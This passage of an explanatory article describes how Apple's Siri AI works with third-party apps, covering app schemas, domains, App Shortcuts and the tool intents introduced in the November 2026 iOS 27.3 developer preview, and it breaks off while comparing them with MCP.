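# Siri AI and third-party apps: Apple's developer preview in the iOS 27.3 betas

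## The November 2026 announcement and the terms needed to follow it

Siri is the voice assistant built into the iPhone, iPad, Mac and most other Apple devices. Siri AI is Apple's name for the version it rebuilt on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Apple released it as a beta with iOS 27 in September 2026. People can speak or type to it, and it answers questions using the web, finds things in their messages, mail and photos, and carries out actions inside apps.

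Until November, Siri AI could handle requests for those actions in a person's own words only if the app fitted a category that Apple had already defined, such as calendars, reminders or messaging. *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs* (Voorhees, 2026) explains that other apps depended mainly on App Shortcuts, which are set phrases that include the app's name.

On 3 November 2026 Apple lifted that limit, though so far only for developers. It released betas of version 27.3 of its operating systems for the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro headset, and with them an early-access program called the Siri AI Developer Preview. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*, quotes the announcement at length. It contains three changes:

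- Developers can give Siri AI custom actions of their own design. Apple's examples are checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order.
- Developers can add app skills, text files that explain how to combine several of an app's actions when someone asks for something complicated.
- Siri AI can find any item that an app has placed in the semantic index of Spotlight, the search feature on Apple devices. Earlier the item had to fit a format of Apple's.

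Apple normally saves changes of this size for its developer conference in June. Greg Pierce, one of the developers whose reactions Tsai collected, had not expected this one before the next conference, and Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*, calls it a "major reversal" for a mid-cycle update. Viticci adds that "any app" means any app whose developer updates its code and connects it to Siri. The public got no new third-party features that day, because developers can test their integrations internally now but, as Levytam (2026) reports in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*, cannot submit them to the App Store until spring.

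### How a language model operates an app

A language model on its own produces only text. To let it book a table or send a message, programmers connect it to software that can do these things, using a technique called tool calling. A tool is an action that the model's output can trigger.

Suppose someone has an app for booking restaurant tables and tells Siri AI, "Get us a table for four at Rosa's on Friday at eight." The model receives the request along with a list of available tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. One tool books tables and needs a restaurant, a time and a number of people. The model matches the request to that tool's description and writes a short structured instruction that names the tool and fills in Rosa's, Friday at 8 p.m. and four people. Conventional software then runs the app's own booking code. The result goes back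 to the model as text, such as a confirmation or a notice that Rosa's has nothing before nine. The model then either writes an answer for the person or calls another tool.

The model interprets the request and the app carries it out, so the model chooses between tools largely by what the developer has written about each one. If a developer labels an input "size" without saying whether it means the size of the party or the table, the model is more likely to make mistakes. Apple engineers made much the same point at an online question session on 5 November, saying that good titles and descriptions help Siri infer the intended values and units, according to notes taken by Gubarenko (2026) in *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26*.

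Other AI assistants use similar arrangements. Voorhees likens Apple's to MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which coding assistants such as Codex and Claude Code call outside software. Unlike most makers of AI assistants, Apple already has a stock of described actions inside the apps on people's phones. Developers have been writing these descriptions since 2022 for other purposes, such as the Shortcuts app, where people build their own automations. Anders Borum, another developer in Tsai's collection, wrote that Apple had done "the obvious (if hard) thing" in mapping tool calling onto these descriptions. Siri AI can use an existing action only after the developer explicitly opens it, and Apple calls an action opened this way a tool intent.

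### Intents, parameters, entities and the index

The descriptions belong to App Intents, a programming framework for telling the operating system what an app can do and what it contains. In *App Intents Is The Engine Behind Some of the Most Delightful Experiences*, Cassinelli relays an Apple engineer's description of it as a way to express an app's "actions and content" to the rest of the system. The framework has a separate term for each.

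An **app intent** is one action. The booking app might declare several: book a table, change a booking, cancel a booking.

A **parameter** is one of the inputs to an app intent, such as the time or the number of people. Some are required, and others are optional until circumstances make them useful. In a developer session, Apple demonstrates this with a timer, whose label is optional. If another timer is already running, the app has Siri ask for a label so that the person can tell the two apart.

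An **entity** is a piece of the app's content, such as a particular restaurant or reservation. Representing the restaurant in a booking request as an entity lets the app connect "Rosa's" to one record with one address, instead of to every restaurant with Rosa in its name. If the developer also marks what is on the screen with the entities it represents, as Apple shows in a sample messaging app, Siri AI can connect the word "this" to one of them. Someone looking at the page for Rosa's could then ask to book a table at "this place."

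The **semantic index** is where Spotlight stores content from apps so that it can search by meaning as well as by matching words. For example, a search for "somewhere quiet for an anniversary" could return a restaurant whose owner describes it as candlelit and intimate, even if its entry shares no words with the search. Systems of this sort usually turn each text into a long series of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and then look for the stored entries whose numbers are closest to those of the request. In the June press release that introduced Siri AI, Apple (2026) wrote that the Spotlight index and the "App Toolbox", the part of the system that handles actions in apps, both work entirely on the device.

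Finding content in an app and acting on it are still separate abilities. If the booking app put its restaurants in the index but didn't open any of its actions to Siri AI, Siri AI could find Rosa's but not book a table there. This is one reason the third change in the November preview matters even to apps that have few actions but a lot of content to look up, such as a recipe collection.

### What "agentic" means here

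Viticci found that the part of Siri AI that organizes all this is called the "agentic planner" in iOS 27's code. "Agentic" here means that the software can work out and carry out several actions in response to one request.

Apple's documentation, which Viticci quotes, gives an example in which a person asks Siri to send their favorite sneakers to their partner in a named messaging app. Siri AI has to find the sneakers among the person's favorites in one app, work out who the partner is, look them up in Contacts and send the information through a second app. No single tool does all of this, so the planner has to pick several and feed the result of one into the next. It may also have to change the plan partway through. If someone asks to move Friday's dinner at Rosa's to Saturday and let a friend know, but Rosa's is full on Saturday, the message should probably wait.

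In the examples in Apple's November announcement, a person asks first, so the word does not mean here that Siri AI works unasked in the background. Gubarenko's notes confirm that an action can, under certain conditions, run without the app opening on the screen, but that is a separate feature, which concerns where the app's code runs and not who started it. Perhaps the closest thing to background work in Apple's 2026 software is Notify Me, a Safari feature that watches a web page for a restock or a price drop. Apple (2026) lists it separately from Siri AI, and a person has to set it up.

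Journalists often use "agentic" in a more ambitious sense, which can make coverage of Siri confusing. In June, Hardawar (2026) praised Apple in *I'm glad Apple isn't hyping up agentic AI (yet)* for concentrating on usable features. On 9 November, six days after the preview opened, Chawake (2026) wrote in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* that Apple could deliver an agentic Siri as early as 2027 and that its chief executive, John Ternus, was pressing engineers to hurry. If that report is right, the Siri Ternus wants must do more than the planner in the 27.3 betas already does.

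### The models underneath, and Google's part in them

Siri AI runs on more than one model. Apple describes a family of five, the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models (AFM). Two run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, which only the more powerful devices can run, has 20 billion, of which it uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. (A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and are unrelated to the parameters of an app intent.) The other three run on Private Cloud Compute, servers designed so that Apple cannot read the data they process: AFM 3 Cloud, a general model built for speed; an image model; and AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the most capable of the family.

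Software called the system orchestrator routes each request. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told reporters in June that the routing is based on how complex the request is and how much personal context it needs, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Cloud Pro is probably the most important model for requests that involve apps, since Apple assigns it "agentic tool use and complex reasoning". The engineers in Gubarenko's notes said that calls to developers' own tools go through Private Cloud Compute and do not work offline in the preview. This is consistent with Cloud Pro handling those calls, but some simple ones might go to the faster AFM 3 Cloud.

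Google's role is harder to determine because Apple's public statements about it differ in emphasis. In a joint statement of 12 January 2026, published by Google (2026), the two companies announced that the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Five months later, Federighi emphasized what Apple does not use from Google. "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," he told reporters, adding that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers, none of Google's app code and no Google Search.

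The two statements are compatible because how Apple made the models is a separate question from what runs when someone talks to Siri. At the same briefing, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said that Apple had trained its models on proprietary data and then refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". This is a form of distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Federighi's denial covers Google's products but not the training. It is therefore misleading to describe Siri AI as the Gemini assistant under another name or to treat Google as only a supplier of computers.

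It is less clear how Cloud Pro was trained. According to MacRumors, Subramanya described the training of the other four models and said that Cloud Pro's quality was similar to that of Google's frontier models. Apple runs Cloud Pro on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers and says the privacy guarantees are the same as in its own. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats the whole family as distilled from unspecified Gemini models. An earlier article from the same company, *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, relays a Bloomberg report that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for access to a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Neither Apple nor Google had confirmed those terms. Apple's overview doesn't give Cloud Pro's size, so the parameter count can't be used to check whether Cloud Pro is related to that Gemini model.

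Apple mostly compares its models with their predecessors. Its in-house graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answers on 64.7 percent of text prompts and the 2025 server model's on 8.7 percent. Cloud Pro improved overall satisfaction with text by roughly another 10 percent over AFM 3 Cloud. Those are large gains from a low base. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a review published with the September release, Viticci (2026) judged the models "vastly behind" the leading American laboratories on benchmarks, and thought Siri AI's real advantages were its place inside the phone, its knowledge of the user and its access to apps. Apple's comparisons also grade the quality of answers, and a model that writes good answers can still pick the wrong tool.

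### From SiriKit to Siri AI

Apple first let outside apps work with Siri in 2016, through a framework called SiriKit. SiriKit supported a fixed set of request types, such as sending a message, making a payment, starting a workout and booking a ride. Apple's software interpreted the user's request and passed the details to the app in a set format. This worked reliably for the supported types, but an app could not use SiriKit for anything else, such as tracking parcels.

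In 2022, iOS 16 introduced App Intents, which instead let developers define their own actions. People could use these actions from Shortcuts, Spotlight and, later, widgets. Siri could also start them, but only when the person said one of the phrases the developer had registered.

In June 2024 Apple promised to close that gap. It announced Apple Intelligence, its name for its AI features, and showed a more personal Siri that would draw on a person's messages and mail, take account of what was on the screen, and act in and across apps. The first Apple Intelligence features arrived that autumn without the new Siri. AppleInsider's *Developers can begin work on an app intent system* describes the disappointment of people who installed iOS 18.1 and found little new in Siri except a glowing animation. Developers could already test a way to make their apps' on-screen content available to the new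 Siri, although it had not been released.

In March 2025 Apple admitted that the personal Siri would take longer than it had planned. That November, Tkachenko (2025) wrote in *It's time for more Siri openness in the Apple ecosystem* that the upgrade would not arrive until 2026 and that users had grown frustrated. The agreement with Google became public in January 2026, and on 8 June Apple introduced the result as Siri AI, "an entirely new version of Siri". Some commentators thought it had come too late. On 9 June, Caswell (2026) asked in *Apple spent years rebuilding Siri* whether ChatGPT and autonomous agents had already changed what people wanted from an assistant.

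Apple released Siri AI to the public with iOS 27 in September 2026, after what Viticci counts as a two-year delay, and still called it a beta. The developers who began building on it in November are working with a preview of new features.

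## App schemas: how Siri AI worked with apps before version 27.3

An app schema is Apple's ready-made definition of a common action or type of content, such as a message or a photo. An action's schema specifies what the action does, which inputs it takes and how it relates to what people say. Apple's *App schema domains*, the reference page that lists the schemas, gives the example of an email app that matches one of its app intents to a schema called `.mail.createDraft`. Siri AI can then start a new draft in that app, whatever name the developer gave the action.

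A domain is a set of schemas for one category of app, such as mail or photos. In *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a session from Apple's June 2026 developer conference, the engineer Dan Niemeyer calls domains "categories of contracts between your app and Siri." The developer provides actions in the form the schemas define but writes no code to interpret what users say. Apple handles that, so "Tell Sam I'm running late" and "message Sam that I'll be there in ten" should both reach the same action.

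### Adopting a schema

Niemeyer demonstrates the process with UnicornChat, a sample messaging app. The developer starts with the app's content, describing contacts, conversations and messages as entities and matching each to the corresponding schema.

The developer next adds an action by typing the name of a schema in Xcode, Apple's programming tool, and picking `sendMessage` from the messages domain. The schema takes a recipient and text, and includes guidance for Siri on what to ask if either is missing. The developer connects those inputs to UnicornChat's existing code for sending messages, and returns the sent message to the system as an entity. Niemeyer then asks Siri to message a unicorn called Glow, and the message goes out without the app opening.

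Some schemas require others. When Niemeyer tries to build the app with only `sendMessage`, the build fails because an app that sends messages through Siri must also be able to draft them when the person has to confirm the text. Xcode can generate an outline of the missing `draftMessage` action, and the developer fills in the rest.

For Siri to find the right contact or message, the developer also adds the app's entities to Spotlight's semantic index and keeps them current as people add, change and delete things. Indexing doesn't suit some apps, such as a music service with millions of songs on a server. These apps can instead receive the person's search terms from Siri and look for matches themselves, but they lose the index's ability to match by meaning. An app can also use both methods. In another June session, Apple shows a sample music app, CosmoTunes, that indexes its playlists but looks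 up songs on request.

The developer's last job is to mark what is on the screen. Without markings, Siri can read the visible text but can't connect it to the app's content, so it can't act on a list of tracks. The developer can mark a whole screen as showing one thing, such as the song now playing, or mark each item in a list separately. If Siri takes too long to work out which track is "the third one", it may ask for clarification or play something else, so Apple suggests letting it fetch the items' labels instead of their full records.

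A developer can also describe how to convert an entity into a form that other apps accept. For example, UnicornChat can export a contact as a standard description of a person, which another app can use to call that person. UnicornChat doesn't have to specify the other app.

### The domains in iOS 27

In late August 2026, shortly before the public release of iOS 27, Apple's list had 23 domains, but only 13 of them worked with Siri AI.

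| Group | Domains | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Audio, calendar, camera, clock, files, mail, maps, messages, notes, phone, photos, reminders, system and in-app search | Siri AI and other Apple Intelligence features |
| Single-purpose | Assistant, visual intelligence | The iPhone's side button in Japan, for voice-based conversational apps; searches with the camera |
| Shortcuts-specific | Books, browser, journaling, presentation, reader, spreadsheet, whiteboard, word processor | The Shortcuts app |

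The Shortcuts-specific domains are easy to misread because they look like any other domain in the documentation. A reply in the Apple forum thread *Shortcut-specific domains?* confirmed that Siri AI does not use them. This may have disappointed developers who started early. Create with Swift's *Creating App Intents using Assistant Schemas*, a tutorial on an earlier version of the system, lists books, journals and browsers among the categories Apple had introduced for Apple Intelligence. In iOS 27, schemas for all three work only in Shortcuts.

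Twelve of the 13 primary domains match apps that Apple includes with the iPhone, such as Music, Calendar, Photos and Reminders. As a result, the third-party apps with the best access to Siri AI were mostly those that compete with Apple's own. Shopping, banking, travel and restaurants had no domain. Neither did payments, workouts or ride booking, though the older SiriKit had supported all three.

The exception is the system and in-app search domain, which Apple says any app can adopt if people can search or open content in it. Someone could ask Siri to find Italian restaurants in a booking app, and Siri would pass the search terms to the app, which would open its results page. The person would still have to book the table by hand.

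Even if an app's category has a domain, the app also doesn't benefit until its developer adds support for it. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, based on a beta, reports that Siri AI could find delivery updates in Apple's Mail app but not in Gmail, even though mail is a primary domain. Google may not have connected Gmail to the new system yet, although a fault in the beta could also be the cause.

### App Shortcuts

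Developers had App Shortcuts for everything outside the domains. Apple's *App Shortcuts* defines an App Shortcut as an app intent packaged with a title, an image, some spoken phrases and optional preset inputs. A hiking app could offer a shortcut that starts a hike on the person's favorite trail, so they don't have to name the trail each time. People can use the shortcuts as soon as they install the app.

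An App Shortcut can perform any action the app offers, but people have much less freedom in how they ask for it than with a schema. Each phrase must include the app's name, according to WWDC Notes' *Design App Shortcuts*, a summary of a 2022 Apple session. Siri can start a schema-based action without the person naming or opening the app, as an Apple engineer explained in the forum thread *Siri discovery without launching the app*. For example, a person can ask in their own words to start a stopwatch in an app from the clock domain, but to start a parking session through an App Shortcut, they need to remember the parking app's name and roughly what its developer expected them to say.

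Apple also allows only ten App Shortcuts per app. In *App Shortcuts Limit (10 per app)*, a developer asked for 30, and Apple's support engineer told them to file a formal request. Ten can be enough for an app with a few central functions, but the limit is more restrictive for something like a project-management app, where people might reasonably ask for dozens of actions.

An Apple engineer nevertheless called App Shortcuts the best way to work with Siri when an app's actions match no domain. The engineer was answering a question in the thread *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence* about an app with tags and visit logs. Another developer in the thread wanted people to be able to say "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4." The setting, speaker and number in that request can all vary, so it is a poor fit for a list of fixed phrases.

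The phrases did not always work in the betas either. In the thread *App Intents + Siri AI*, one developer reported that an action ran properly in the Shortcuts app, but Siri said it couldn't do it and suggested opening the app. Another said that App Shortcut phrases failed about half the time. These are only two reports about unfinished software, but they show how little a developer could do when a phrase failed and no schema was available.

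### When several apps share a schema

If a person has several messaging apps that use `sendMessage` and doesn't name one, Siri looks at their history to choose between them, according to the Apple engineers whose answers Gubarenko recorded in November. For example, someone who always messages a particular friend in one app probably wants that app again.

Siri's own record of that history covers only the actions people take through Siri or Shortcuts. When someone taps the send button inside an app, the system has no record of the message unless the app reports it. Apple calls such a report a donation. UnicornChat donates a `sendMessage` action, including the recipient, each time a person sends a message inside the app. The system keeps these donations in a temporary log. After enough of them, Siri may infer that a person who says "send a message to Glow" from the Home Screen wants to use UnicornChat.

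Donations also let Siri track activities in progress. If a driver starts a route by tapping in a navigation app and later asks Siri to add a stop, Siri needs a record of that route, which the donation provides. Apple describes the same use for stopwatches.

An app could try to win more requests by reporting actions that never happened. Apple tells developers that donations must reflect what people do and warns that the system may ignore an app that donates excessively. Even when donations are accurate, this method favors apps that people already use. A newly installed messaging app has no history, so its users will probably have to name it in requests for a while.

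### Apps that fit no domain

Jordan Morgan develops Elite Hoops, an app in which basketball coaches keep their teams, plays and practice plans. None of the domains covers this. According to Morgan's *Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains* (2026), before 27.3 a coach could say "add a player to a team in Elite Hoops" to start an App Shortcut, and Siri would then ask for the team and the player's name, position and jersey number. Siri could also open the team afterwards, but only if Morgan had already linked the two actions in a shortcut.

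That is still useful to a coach with a few minutes to spare, but it is more like filling in a form aloud than asking an assistant for something, and it can be slower than typing. Tool intents, which arrived with the November preview, are meant to let the coach give all the details in one sentence.

"Domains were never going to work," Morgan writes, because apps are too varied for any set of categories Apple could define. Apple's own teaching materials offer some support for this. In June, zulfishah asked on Apple's forum what to do about actions that resemble none of the schemas (*Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*). Another developer in the thread pointed out that Apple teaches App Intents with a sample hiking app, and that a hiking trail fits no domain. Siri AI would not have been able to compare two trails in an app that followed Apple's example exactly.

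Developers in the thread looked for ways around the limit. One, whose app held plain text, asked which schema to use, and an Apple representative suggested the one for creating notes. Because Siri could not reach an app's actions, another developer proposed building an AI agent into the app and registering it under the messages domain, so that people could ask Siri to "message" the agent with their requests. The developer had not tested this.

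It is unclear how far the limit applied to finding content, as opposed to acting on it. The same developer reported that Apple's engineers repeatedly said at a question session that apps needed a schema only for actions, not to make content discoverable. But according to Niemeyer's session, an entity must match a schema for Siri to understand what it is, and in its November announcement Apple presented the ability to find any indexed item as new. The engineers may have been talking about Spotlight's own search results, where an item can appear even if Siri AI cannot answer questions about it.

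### Electric cars in the July beta

In early July, testers of the third iOS 27 beta found that Siri AI could read the battery level of some electric cars, which was puzzling because no domain covers vehicles. *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) collected their reports. Two people got an answer for their Teslas through Tessie, an app from another company, but the official Tesla app did not appear to work. A third person got an answer through Ford's app, while one of Lovejoy's colleagues tried another electric car and could not get an answer. When the feature worked, Siri first asked for permission to use the app.

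The Tesla reports suggest that the difference was in the apps, not the cars. Cult of Mac's *Siri AI can now talk to your iPhone apps* called the support "inconsistent" and noted that Apple had not published a list of compatible apps. The article suggested that the feature relied on App Intents.

Another possible explanation is that Siri AI could still use older SiriKit requests. Apple's *Car Commands*, part of the SiriKit documentation, includes a standard request for a car's current power level. If so, Siri AI would work with any car app whose developer had added this request and fail with the rest, which is the pattern the testers saw. No one has confirmed this explanation.

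A developer's test of a different app shows that some SiriKit code still ran on iOS 27. jasonmarr's *Supporting legacy INAddTasksIntent and the new .reminders.createReminder App Intent schema* describes a list app that supported both SiriKit and the new reminders schema. Siri used the SiriKit code on a device without Apple Intelligence and the schema on a device with it. This doesn't settle the car question, because cars, unlike reminders, have no schema that can take over from SiriKit.

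Either way, the July reports are weak evidence that Siri AI could already work with apps of any kind. All the successes involved only the battery level, and nobody reported Siri AI carrying out an action in one of these apps.

### Apple's case for keeping schemas

Apple kept the domains when it opened Siri AI to other actions in November. Voorhees reports that, at an online session that week, Apple told developers that schemas were still their best chance of getting Siri to respond, because it had already made sure they work. Apple's *Getting started with the App Intents framework* similarly advises developers to define custom intents for what is unique to their apps but build common actions from schemas whenever possible.

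This is Apple's judgment of its own design, but there is good reason to believe it. Create with Swift explains that Apple trains its models on the patterns that schemas follow. Apple can also test a schema such as `sendMessage` with thousands of wordings before any developer adopts it, and every messaging app then benefits. Apple can't do this for an action that a developer invents later. The engineers in Gubarenko's notes warned that if Apple automatically opened existing app intents to Siri AI, the intents might work for obvious requests and fail for unusual ones.

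Apple's argument doesn't answer Morgan's, since a well-tested schema for email doesn't help a basketball coach. Morgan is right about how many apps the domains leave out, and Apple is probably right that Siri AI will be more dependable inside them. If an app has some features that fit the domains and others that don't, it makes sense to use both methods. For example, Elite Hoops might one day use Apple's calendar schemas for its practice schedule and actions that Morgan designs for its players and plays.

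## Tool intents: how any app can offer its own actions to Siri AI

A tool intent is an app intent that a developer has opened to Siri AI. The developer decides what the action does, which inputs it takes and how to describe it, and the intent doesn't have to match any of Apple's schemas.

Some developers had wanted this since at least June. At a question session during Apple's developer conference that month, someone asked why the company had chosen "hard-coded schemas instead of a dynamic approach like GPT or Claude." Others couldn't tell whether Siri AI could use custom actions at all. One developer in zulfishah's forum thread found Apple's documentation "ambiguous and at times contradictory" on this. Since the November preview, Siri AI has been able to use custom actions if the developer opts in.

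### Making a tool intent

The developer first writes the app intent. Apple's framework overview, *App Intents*, points out that every app already has code to perform its actions, such as playing music. Elite Hoops, Jordan Morgan's basketball app, must have code that runs when a coach saves a new player's details. The app intent lets the system run that code from outside the app, so the developer usually doesn't have to rebuild the feature.

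The next job is to describe the action and its parameters in plain language. For adding a player, the wording might look like this (the example is illustrative and not taken from Elite Hoops):

| Part of the app intent | Possible description |
|---|---|
| The action | Adds a new player to one of the coach's teams. Does not change players who are already on a team. |
| Team | The existing team that the player will join. |
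| Name | The player's name as it should appear on the roster. |
| Position | The position the player usually plays, such as point guard or center. |
| Jersey number | The number on the player's shirt. |

A coach looking at the app can see that a box marked "Number" next to a picture of a shirt means the jersey number, but the model has only the text. The second sentence about the action is useful for the same reason. Without it, the model might pick this tool when a coach wants to correct the position of a player already on the team.

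Specific error descriptions also help. Since June, developers have been able to supply their own description of a failure, according to Apple's *App Intents updates*, a list of changes to the framework. "Number 12 is already taken" is much more useful to a person, and probably to the model, than a general error.

Finally, the developer opts the app intent in by adding what Morgan calls a "new macro," a short marker in the app's source code that generates more code. Schemas already work this way. In Apple's sample code, one line above an action identifies it as the schema for adding something to a playlist and points to a definition Apple has written and tested. A tool intent has no such definition, so the developer's own descriptions have to take its place.

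Some features on Apple's systems also require an entitlement, a permission that Apple grants to an app. Morgan mentions only the macro when describing how to open actions to Siri AI, and according to Gubarenko's notes, the Apple engineers who took questions on 5 November described adoption as a small code change. This suggests that developers can start without an entitlement, although Apple could require one before accepting these apps into the App Store.

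Viticci says developers must first modernize their App Intents, which sounds like a bigger job. Both descriptions are probably accurate, but for different apps. If an app already has clearly described actions, opening them to Siri AI may take an afternoon. A developer who wrote a few quick actions for Shortcuts in 2022 may have to rewrite the descriptions, add missing inputs and turn some of the app's content into entities. To help, Apple offers a tool called Siri Integration Advisor and a set of instructions for AI coding assistants in Xcode, which Voorhees says can add Siri support to an app and test it.

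### Why existing actions stay closed until a developer opens them

Siri AI can't use an app's existing intents until the developer opts in. Opening them all automatically would have made many apps work with Siri AI at once, without any effort from their developers. Even App Shortcuts, which people can already start through Siri, need a separate opt-in. When asked why, Apple's engineers said that choosing a tool for a freely worded request is a different problem from matching a set phrase.

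With an App Shortcut, the developer writes the phrases and can try each one before releasing the app. The names of the app's other actions have little effect on whether a phrase works. With a tool intent, the model compares whatever the person says with the descriptions of all the tools available at that moment. Suppose Elite Hoops had one action for removing a player from a team and another for changing the starting lineup. A coach who says "take Maya out for Saturday" almost certainly means the lineup, but the model could choose the other action if that action's description says only "Takes a player out."

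Older actions are especially prone to this because their developers wrote them for people to pick by hand. In the Shortcuts app, a person chooses an action from a list that shows its name next to its app's icon, then fills in the details. "Remove" may be a good enough name there, and someone who picks the wrong action will probably notice before running it.

The opt-in is meant to make developers check how Siri AI handles an action before they release it. It can't guarantee that they will, since nothing in the engineers' answer suggests that Apple requires a particular test score. If a developer has stopped updating an app, Siri AI can't use its actions, even those that would have worked without changes, so the number of apps in Shortcuts is a poor guide to how many will work with Siri AI. Apple has accepted this slower start in return for fewer mistakes, which seems reasonable when a mistake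 can delete someone's data.

### Adding Maya to the Tigers

In Morgan's main example of what the new system is for, a coach asks Siri to "add Maya to the Tigers in Elite Hoops," explains that Maya is a point guard and wears number 12, and then asks to open that team. Elite Hoops already has one app intent for creating a player and another for opening a team.

Morgan says Siri AI should handle the request by finding the Tigers, filling in Maya's details, adding her and opening the team. The calls might look like this, though the tool names, record number and layout are illustrative.

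```
Look up   team called "Tigers"
Result    Tigers, record T-07

Call 1    Add Player
          team:           T-07
          name:           Maya
          position:       point guard
          jersey number:  12
Result    Maya is now on the Tigers

Call 2    Open Team
          team:           T-07
Result    Elite Hoops opens at the Tigers
```

The lookup is necessary because the action needs a specific team and the coach has given only a name. Siri AI might find the team in the semantic index, or Elite Hoops might search its own records. If the coach has under-12 and under-14 teams that are both called the Tigers, Siri AI should ask which one Maya is joining.

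For the first call, the model has to fill four inputs from two sentences. It has to match "she" to Maya and interpret "point guard" as a position and 12 as her shirt number, not her age. Elite Hoops then adds her to the team with its own code, as it would if the coach had typed the details.

The second call reuses the record from the first, because "that team" can only mean the Tigers. It also has to bring Elite Hoops onto the screen, which isn't necessary for adding a player. Developers can specify whether each action runs in the background, the foreground or either.

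Morgan then imagines the coach asking for the "press break" plays, used to get the ball past defenders who press all over the court, and saying the team will run them tonight. Siri AI finds the plays by their names or notes. The coach then asks it to email those notes to Coach Jones using Mail, without naming Elite Hoops again or listing the plays.

Morgan makes modest claims here. Siri AI could identify the plays because the coach had just specified them, and adding Maya to the team would give it no information about tonight's game. People could also already build a shortcut that finds plays and emails them. With tool intents, the coach can get the same result by asking, without planning the steps beforehand.

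The example describes the design, not a test result. Morgan published it on 4 November, one day after the preview opened, and wrote about adding the macro as something still to do. The request is also fairly easy, since the coach names the app and gives every detail the action needs. "Maya's joining the Tigers and she's taking Zoe's number" would be harder, because Siri AI would have to look up Zoe's number and somebody would have to decide Zoe's new one.

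### How many tools, and how large

Each app can have up to 40 tool intents, four times the limit for App Shortcuts, but the engineers advised developers to offer only those needed for things people would want to do. They also recommended giving each tool one clear purpose, such as searching for a product or adding it to a cart.

Gubarenko gives no reason in the notes for the limit of 40. One likely reason is that the model has to consider every available tool when it handles a request, so a longer list takes more time to process and makes it easier to confuse one tool with another. In the notes, the limit applies to tool intents, so actions built from Apple's schemas probably don't count toward it.

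In TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026), a summary of a podcast discussion, Matthew Cassinelli suggests that developers treat their app's menu bar as a list of possible actions and start with those people are likely to request from Siri. This is a good way to find candidates, but developers of large apps will have to be selective. The menus of a professional photo editor or word processor can hold more than 40 commands, and many, such as showing a ruler, are quicker to click than to ask for.

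An app can also use up its allowance faster than its developer expects. The engineers said an action for opening something generally has to be tied to one type of content, so Elite Hoops might need separate tools for opening a team, a play, a drill and a practice plan. The engineers weren't sure whether one of Apple's schemas for opening content could cover all of these, and suggested that developers try it.

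In June, a developer asked in the Apple forum thread *App Intents* whether an app could give Siri AI a single conversational entry point or had to split its abilities into separate actions. Tool intents accept free text as an input, so an app could probably pass the person's whole request to its own AI model. But Siri AI would then have only one vaguely described tool, which would be hard to match to the right requests. It also couldn't combine one part of the app with an action in another app. The advice to keep tools focused suits the way the planner works better.

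### What a single call can contain

A tool intent can take several values from one spoken request, which the engineers contrasted with the limits of App Shortcuts. This should suit the developer mentioned earlier who wanted people to be able to say "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4." The speaker, the setting and the number can be parameters of one tool, and the developer no longer has to anticipate how people will phrase the request.

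A developer can combine several values into one structured input. The engineers' example was a flight search, which might include two airports, two dates, a number of passengers and a class of travel. Siri AI creates this input when someone asks for a flight. The input is an entity, but unlike a team or a restaurant, it exists only for that request and doesn't correspond to anything already stored in the app. The developer can use the same structure in several tools, such as one that searches for flights and another that watches their prices.

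### Many items at once

If a coach asks Siri AI to mark all 15 players as present at practice, the planner could call a single-player tool 15 times, once for each player. The engineers recommended against this and told developers to write a batch action, which accepts a list of items in one call.

Batch actions should be faster, because the model doesn't have to write a new instruction for every player. They should also be more reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gets each call right 98 percent of the time and that its errors are independent. It would then complete 15 separate calls without a mistake only about 74 percent of the time, and 30 calls about 55 percent of the time. At any error rate above zero, the chance of a mistake grows with the number of calls. With a batch action, the model still has to choose the right tool and players, but only once.

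The framework has an input type, EntityCollection, for long lists. Normally the system fetches the full record of every item before an action begins. According to Apple, an EntityCollection stores only the items' identifiers and fetches the rest when the app needs it. An app archiving 500 old practice plans, for example, may need only their identifiers, not their contents.

A single call that changes hundreds of items can also do more damage if the model misunderstands the request. The June changes to App Intents included several features that could help, although Apple did not introduce them specifically for tool intents. A developer can make an action reversible, give it extra time to run in the background while it reports progress, and clean up if the person cancels it partway through.

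### Steps that must happen in order

Siri AI can combine tools by itself, as it does for Maya and the Tigers. But the planner chooses the steps each time, so a developer can't be certain they will always be the same. The engineers advised developers to put steps that must always run in a fixed order into one tool.

This hardly matters for the Tigers. If Elite Hoops can't add Maya because someone else has number 12, opening the team anyway does no harm, and the coach can see who has the number. It would matter a great deal in a pharmacy app that has to check a person's allergies before ordering a medicine. If the check and the order were separate tools, the model might someday order the medicine without checking. Combining them into one tool lets the app's own code run the check every time, however the person phrases the request. An app skill can describe the right sequence to Siri AI, but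 the engineers stressed that it can't enforce it.

Developers therefore have to decide which parts of a task to leave to the model. Small tools give it more freedom to handle requests that nobody anticipated, while larger ones are more predictable but do fewer things. An app could sensibly use small tools for finding and opening content and larger ones for spending money or deleting things.

A tool intent can't automatically operate an app on another device. When a participant asked about an iPhone app that controls a Mac app, the engineers replied that an action started on the iPhone does not run in the Mac app, and recommended building the actions into both apps. The developer has to write any code that passes commands or data between them.

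### Comparison with the Model Context Protocol

Voorhees's comparison with MCP fits the basic mechanism well. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published MCP in 2024 as an open standard. A developer writes a program called an MCP server, which gives an assistant a list of tools and carries out the model's calls to them. An app with tool intents does much the same.

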